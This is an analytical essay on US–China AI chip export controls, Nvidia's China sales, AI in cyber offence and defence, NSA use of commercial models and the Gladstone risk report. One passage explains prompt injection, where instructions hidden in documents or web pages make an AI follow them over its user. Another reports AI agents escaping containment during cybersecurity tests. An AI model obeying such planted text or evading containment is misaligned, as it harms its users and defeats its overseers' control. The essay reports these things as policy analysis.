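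On 21 November Schneider and Baker discussed reports that Applied Materials, the American toolmaker, was under criminal investigation on suspicion of sending equipment to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary without the necessary licences. Applied settled the civil case in February 2026, agreeing to pay BIS about $252 million. The company said that the Justice Department had closed its own investigation without taking action. The shipments dated from 2021 and 2022 and broke restrictions that followed SMIC's addition to the Entity List in 2020, so the case is little evidence of how well the October 2022 rules were drafted. The penalty came more than five years after SMIC's listing, which shows how long enforcement can take.

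On 5 December, Stephan gave the example of what Baker called the US decision "not to trust the Saudis as partners in restricting China's AI ambitions". He was probably referring to a report that Washington had made a Saudi-backed fund sell its stake in an American AI chip start-up. The October 2023 rules had also just extended the licence requirement for the best chips to Saudi Arabia and many other countries, to stop China from getting the chips indirectly. In November 2025, however, the Commerce Department authorised the Saudi state-backed company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security conditions.

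### Did Nvidia have much to fear?

On 31 May 2023, Atik and Baker agreed that Nvidia had much to fear from a Chinese effort to build a national champion in AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been warning that China would make its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. Baker thought that "in the long run" the chip wars might be the disaster Huang foresaw.

Nvidia did lose most of its Chinese business, because of government intervention as well as competition from a rival. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. It relented that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. According to the Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), Washington had approved the H20 only in limited quantities by October. In December 2025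 Trump agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip with a score of about 15,800, with the US government taking 25 per cent. He had refused to let China have the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design.

The H200 trade was brief. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, announced the halt without giving a reason. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) adds that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia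 Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Losing China has not been a disaster for Nvidia. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put total revenue for the same quarter at $115.8 billion, so the licensed Chinese sales were about 2 per cent. Nvidia's revenue was $7.2 billion in the last quarter it had reported before Atik and Baker spoke. They were right that Beijing would back a domestic rival, and Chinese companies that might have bought from Nvidia now buy from Huawei, but they underestimated how much Nvidia would sell elsewhere. Their forecast was about the long run, and it would look better if Huawei began winning large customers outside China.

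### Slower progress or faster self-reliance?

People who think the controls worked point to the gap in available computing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip sold in the United States, with the best one Nvidia could export under the rules. The B300 had 23.6 times the total processing performance of the H20, which was the best exportable chip until Nvidia was allowed to sell the H200. That change cut the gap to 3.54 times. Per dollar, the gaps were 5.16 and 2.57 times. These estimates leave out memory, where the H20 was strong, and assume that smugglers and non-American chipmakers make no difference, so they show the most the controls could have achieved.

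Chinese companies have also made efforts to use American chips abroad. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited credible reports that they were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It asked cloud companies for comments but did not issue a rule covering remote access until November 2026. That three-year gap supports Baker's complaint about the controls better than the October 2023 rewrite did. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

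Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200s, or a little over 200 B300s, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the work across several buildings. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because BIS fears that chips sent there will reach China.

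In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones. In November, the Business Times cited unnamed sources saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to Nvidia chips. Moonshot has an interest in how people see the controls, but if the estimate is right, American chips still matter a great deal to one of China's best AI companies.

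The case against the controls is that they created the market for Nvidia's replacement. Del Sozzo and colleagues argued that such restrictions give the targeted country strong incentives to develop alternatives and encourage researchers to get more out of the chips they have. SemiAnalysis reported that, by late 2023, several of China's largest cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, which it ranked between Nvidia's A100 and H100 in performance. A few months of lag is also a small gain from four years of controls, especially if China eventually ends up with a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

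But Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, so it would have pursued self-reliance anyway. Huawei's early success also depended partly on TSMC. In 2024 TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a 910B, and TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese design company through which Huawei had apparently obtained it. The controls on chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, while the controls on chipmaking machines limited how many chips SMIC could make for Huawei. The limit on production seems to have had the stronger effect so far, but it will weaken if China learns to build the machines itself.

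## The AI contest with China and AI in spying, hacking and war

Even if chip controls slow China down, Washington still has to work out what China is doing with the chips it has. On 28 June 2023 Schneider explained how hard it would be to keep China from surprising the United States in AI. Baker's notes don't include his reasons, but the main one is probably that outsiders can't see much of China's AI work. Training a new AI model looks like any other work in a data centre, so it is harder to detect than a missile test, which shows up on radar. Researchers can also find ways to get a better model from the same chips, which customs records won't show.

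Schneider's worry looked justified in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model shocked investors and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. But DeepSeek had published a detailed paper on V3, the model R1 was built on, a month earlier, so the surprise came less from Chinese secrecy than from Americans not paying attention.

### Racing to regulate

The same episode covered a plan by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to produce bipartisan AI legislation within months. Schneider admired the plan, but Baker was sceptical. Baker also wrote that anyone who complained that Europe or China was getting ahead in AI regulation "doesn't quite understand the race we're running". He was referring to Senator Mark Warner, and a month earlier he had mocked Senator Richard Blumenthal for the same complaint. He evidently thought the race was to build the technology, and that a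 country could lose it by regulating its own companies too soon.

The usual reply is that the first country to regulate often sets the rules for everyone, because companies that want to sell there adopt its standards worldwide. Some evidence soon supported Baker, however. According to The Cyberlaw Podcast's notes for 6 September, China had watered down its AI rules in August and moved towards the voluntary approach of the United States and Britain, at least "for now".

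He was also right to be sceptical about Schumer, who began closed-door sessions for senators that September. The panelist Sultan Meghji suspected that agreement on a law would be hard to reach. Jim Dempsey saw more room for agreement but still didn't expect anything to pass. By 17 October the panel was discussing how badly the Senate was splitting. In May 2024 Schumer's group asked for a lot of research money in a published "roadmap" but proposed little specific regulation. In June 2026 President Trump used an executive order to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models.

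### Nuclear weapons, drones and Taiwan

On 21 November 2023 Schneider reviewed Xi Jinping's meeting with President Biden near San Francisco and speculated about China's strategy in the global debate over AI rules. Baker wrote that nobody disputed that it made sense to discuss the risks of letting AI run nuclear command and control. He found China's interest in discussing AI and military drones more puzzling.

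Taiwan may explain it. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. Limits on AI in drones would have hampered that plan. Weaver said on the show in September that drones might change the course of a war over Taiwan. But China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it would also have given up a lot under such limits.

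The 2023 meeting produced only a promise to talk, and officials met in Geneva the following May. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington conceded very little. Savage reported in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans' private data* that an American memo from the previous month already required humans to stay involved in carrying out a president's decision to launch or stop a nuclear strike. The Lima statement has no means of verification and does not cover AI in the early-warning systems that would tell a president an attack was coming, where a mistake could be just as dangerous. Biden and Xi announced no agreement on drones.

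Alperovitch's book, *World on the Brink*, is about preventing the war in which those drones would be used. It opens with a scenario in which China invades Taiwan. In an interview with Baker on 22 April 2024, he said he had based the scenario on conversations with Taiwanese leaders and military experts, and on his own analysis of the terrain. He described the rivalry as a second Cold War and wanted to deter China by military, economic, diplomatic and technological means. He argued that the United States should move critical supply chains out of China and slow China's progress in chips, and that slowing it would require continued help from Japan and the Netherlands.

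He also thought China had serious structural problems. Its population is about to shrink sharply, and it may fall into the "middle-income trap", in which a country becomes too expensive for cheap manufacturing before it can compete in advanced industries. If he is right, the United States mostly needs to buy time. But Chinese leaders could see the same trends and act before their position gets worse.

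Chip controls make this calculation harder. An invasion would probably wreck TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and China has less to lose from that if it can't buy their best chips. China still buys many of TSMC's less advanced chips, though, and a war would harm it far beyond the loss of those chips. Alperovitch's strategy seems sensible overall, but moving supply chains has proved much slower than restricting exports, as China showed in 2025 when it used its rare earths as leverage.

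### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

In 2020, well before ChatGPT, Baker interviewed Ben Buchanan about AI and hacking. Buchanan led work on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and later advised the Biden White House on AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Means Superfuzzing plus Whaling at Scale* summarises his view that AI was better for defence than offence, "and probably even better for propaganda". Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks it, and whaling means aiming fraudulent messages at senior people. Buchanan also explained how a defender could "poison" an attacker's AI. Baker was scared by the possibility that China was already experimenting with this against Silicon Valley's content-moderation systems.

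On 4 April 2023 Alperovitch and Baker discussed Microsoft's Security Copilot, an early commercial product that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to help security staff investigate attacks. They questioned whether it would be a "game changer", but Baker wrote that it suggested a role for "bespoke AI tools". That June he rejected the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that good AI would stop people from using AI for crime. Baker argued that more encryption had not stopped the crimes that encryption made possible, and asked why more AI would stop the crimes that AI made possible.

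The biggest test so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Schneider interviewed Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official in charge of cyber policy. Mythos had found flaws that had survived for decades in widely used code, including a 27-year-old one in software that experts considered secure. Buchanan stressed that Mythos was a general-purpose model, which counted against the "bespoke" prediction. However, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering governments a specialised competitor, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

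Buchanan now thought that if anyone could use Mythos freely, it would "clearly benefit the offense", at least in the near term. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw and write a repair, which everyone who uses the software then has to install. Some old programs no longer have anyone to repair them, and the operators of a power plant can't shut it down every fortnight for an update. AI can also help attackers scout the target, get in, stay hidden, move through the network and steal data or do damage. Sulmeyer thought it might help most with staying hidden, because a program that adapts on the spot could blend in with normal activity.

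This only partly reverses what Buchanan said in 2020. He told Schneider that his research at the time had already concluded that AI could, in theory, help at every stage of an attack. The advantage could also plausibly return to defenders, because once developers have repaired the old flaws, they can use the same models to check new code before releasing it. Buchanan hoped that AI would eventually make it practical to prove mathematically that important programs are secure, though he said that was a long way off.

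Much depends on whether defenders or attackers get the best model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos to about 40 organisations so they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a similar model, and later expanded to about 150. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expected comparable tools to be widely available within six to 24 months. Baker's comparison with encryption is weak here, because attackers can't use a flaw once a defender has repaired it. The comparison works better for fraud, which doesn't depend on a software flaw that can be repaired.

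Others had reached a similar view of the near term before Mythos appeared. CNAS (2025) wrote that its researcher Caleb Withers had explained in an interview how the most advanced models "shift the balance in favor of attackers". According to the NSA, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned on 22 June 2026 that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". Buchanan's short answer from 2020 therefore looks wrong for now, but it could still be right in the long run.

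AI systems are also targets. On 12 September 2023 Scott Shapiro, a Yale law professor who had written a history of hacking, explained that an attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will later read, and the system may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. Language models receive instructions and other text as one stream and have no reliable way to distinguish them. Shapiro pointed out that the danger grows when a model can act in other programs, such as email.

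Baker's notes predicted that this would be hard to fix except by imagining each attack and designing a defence against it. That prediction has held up very well. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers might never fully eliminate the problem. The problem is particularly awkward for spies, because an agency that uses AI to read intercepted messages is feeding it text written by its adversaries.

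### The NSA did not sit out

On 2 April 2024 the panel discussed an article arguing that the NSA might "have to sit out the AI revolution". Baker credited Kris with explaining why in the notes, published by The Volokh Conspiracy as *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*. Training a model takes enormous amounts of data, but rules and traditions restrict intelligence agencies' access to data about Americans, and almost every large collection of text contains such data.

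More than 7,000 NSA employees were already using generative AI by July 2024, according to Defense One (2024). That November the White House released guidance that removed much of the legal obstacle. As Savage reported, an agency that acquires a commercial model trained on Americans' data has generally not "collected" that data. If an analyst learns something new about an American from the model, it counts as collected only if the analyst copies, saves or uses it.

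The old restrictions still apply if an agency trains a model further on Americans' data it already holds. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) argued that this makes little sense. An agency can delete a database record after a fixed number of years, but a model trained on the record usually contains no copy to delete, only slightly different weights. Feldman expected cautious agencies to give up building their own models and buy commercial ones they can't properly inspect. The article proposed exempting models with verifiable privacy protections.

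Caution is justified because models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. Feldman thought technical safeguards, such as adding random noise during training or filtering the answers, could increasingly manage this risk. But privacy problems can arise without memorisation. Just Security pointed out that the NSA's database contains a vast number of Americans' emails and calls, and that a language model can piece together information from thousands of documents that older tools could read only one at a time.

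Kris was therefore right about training, but the article was wrong about the result. The NSA bought access to AI models, and its main difficulty now is dependence on suppliers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency by June, but said that any use in offensive operations was unconfirmed.

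The administration's own export controls of June 2026, which took Claude Fable 5 offline, also covered Mythos 5. Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose access to it, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Several suppliers would at least make the agency less vulnerable to a dispute with one of them.

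It is harder to establish what the NSA gets from these models. Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. The *Economist*'s defence editor later cited an official who said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorised security test. Sorting collected data is a more ordinary use, but it may matter more. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, said in September that the agency was looking at how AI could sort through far more of what it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expected analysts to do work "much more quickly" that now takes days or weeks.

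### Choosing targets and changing minds

Episode 500, on 11 April 2024, covered the use of AI in killing. The Israeli magazine *+972* had reported that Israel's army used a system called Lavender to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The magazine's anonymous military sources said that the system marked as many as 37,000 people, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

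Weaver was critical of Israel's approach, and Baker wrote, "I am less so." The notes don't include either man's reasons. A human check that lasts 20 seconds can't catch many errors, and the system's speed lets an army act on far more of them. A defender could reply that armies have always worked from imperfect intelligence, and that a computer might make fewer mistakes than tired officers. The number of people killed also depends on human choices, such as whether to bomb a man at home with his family.

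Baker took the targeting story much more seriously than a *New York Times* story about Israel's use of face recognition in Gaza, which he and Stephan had called largely empty the week before. He predicted that AI targeting was far more likely than killer robots to "sweep the world". It had already begun to spread. In February 2024, an American commander's technology chief had said that the US military used AI to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. The importance of AI targeting is still hard to judge. In the Mythos interview two years later, Schneider called cyber the most dramatic use of AI in national security, but added that targeting was "kind of TBD".

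The same episode covered a Microsoft report on Chinese influence campaigns. According to Baker's summary, Rosenzweig concluded that China was using AI on social media to advance its interests and probe American weaknesses, but without "much effect". OpenAI reported similar findings in May 2024, saying that several covert campaigns, including a Chinese one, had used its models without noticeably increasing their audiences.

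This seems to conflict with Buchanan's view that AI would be especially good for propaganda. In 2020 he and his colleagues at Georgetown had GPT-3, an early language model, write short messages about Afghanistan and policy towards China, and the messages measurably changed some readers' opinions. But people in an experiment have to read the messages, whereas most people either never see a fake account's posts or ignore them. AI has made persuasive text much easier to produce, but finding an audience that trusts the writer is still difficult. Rosenzweig was right about the campaigns of 2024, though his conclusion doesn't rule out more effective ones.

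### The Gladstone report

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a report on the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people and released the report on 11 March 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The report warned that people could use AI as a weapon, for instance in cyberattacks, and that developers could lose control of their own systems. Competition made both dangers worse, because a company that slowed down to be careful might lose to one that didn't.

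*Time* reported that Gladstone's report called for a new federal agency to limit the computing power developers could use to train a model. Above a lower threshold, developers would need the government's permission. The report also suggested urgently considering a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for violators, and tighter controls on making and exporting AI chips.

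Greg Allen of CSIS told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power. Like the 2022 chip thresholds, the limit would go out of date, because better training methods can make a model below it as dangerous as those it was meant to stop.

Kris summarised the report on the podcast on 2 April 2024, and Baker found its account of the danger more persuasive than the regulations it proposed. He criticised people who dismissed catastrophic risk, writing that some wanted to have a clever opinion and many feared that talk of the end of the world would distract attention from face recognition. He had been less sure of the danger the previous October, when he and Shapiro wondered how dangerous AI could be if the best models got multiplication right only 85 per cent of the time.

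Later events have undercut that doubt and supported the report's warnings. Mythos showed that a general-purpose model could be a serious cyber weapon. CNAS noted that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were failures of control, though they fell far short of the catastrophe Gladstone feared.

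Washington has mostly rejected Gladstone's remedies. Trump's order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners, and it forbids a compulsory licensing system. The White House also left models with published weights out of the testing programme. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who complained that a company can't see or contest the test used to judge its model.

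The administration officially adopted the lighter regulation Baker preferred when it signed an order against licensing. But within weeks it had forced Fable 5 offline with a private export-control letter. A licensing agency like the one Gladstone wanted would have been slower and more burdensome, but Anthropic would probably have known the rules before it released the model.
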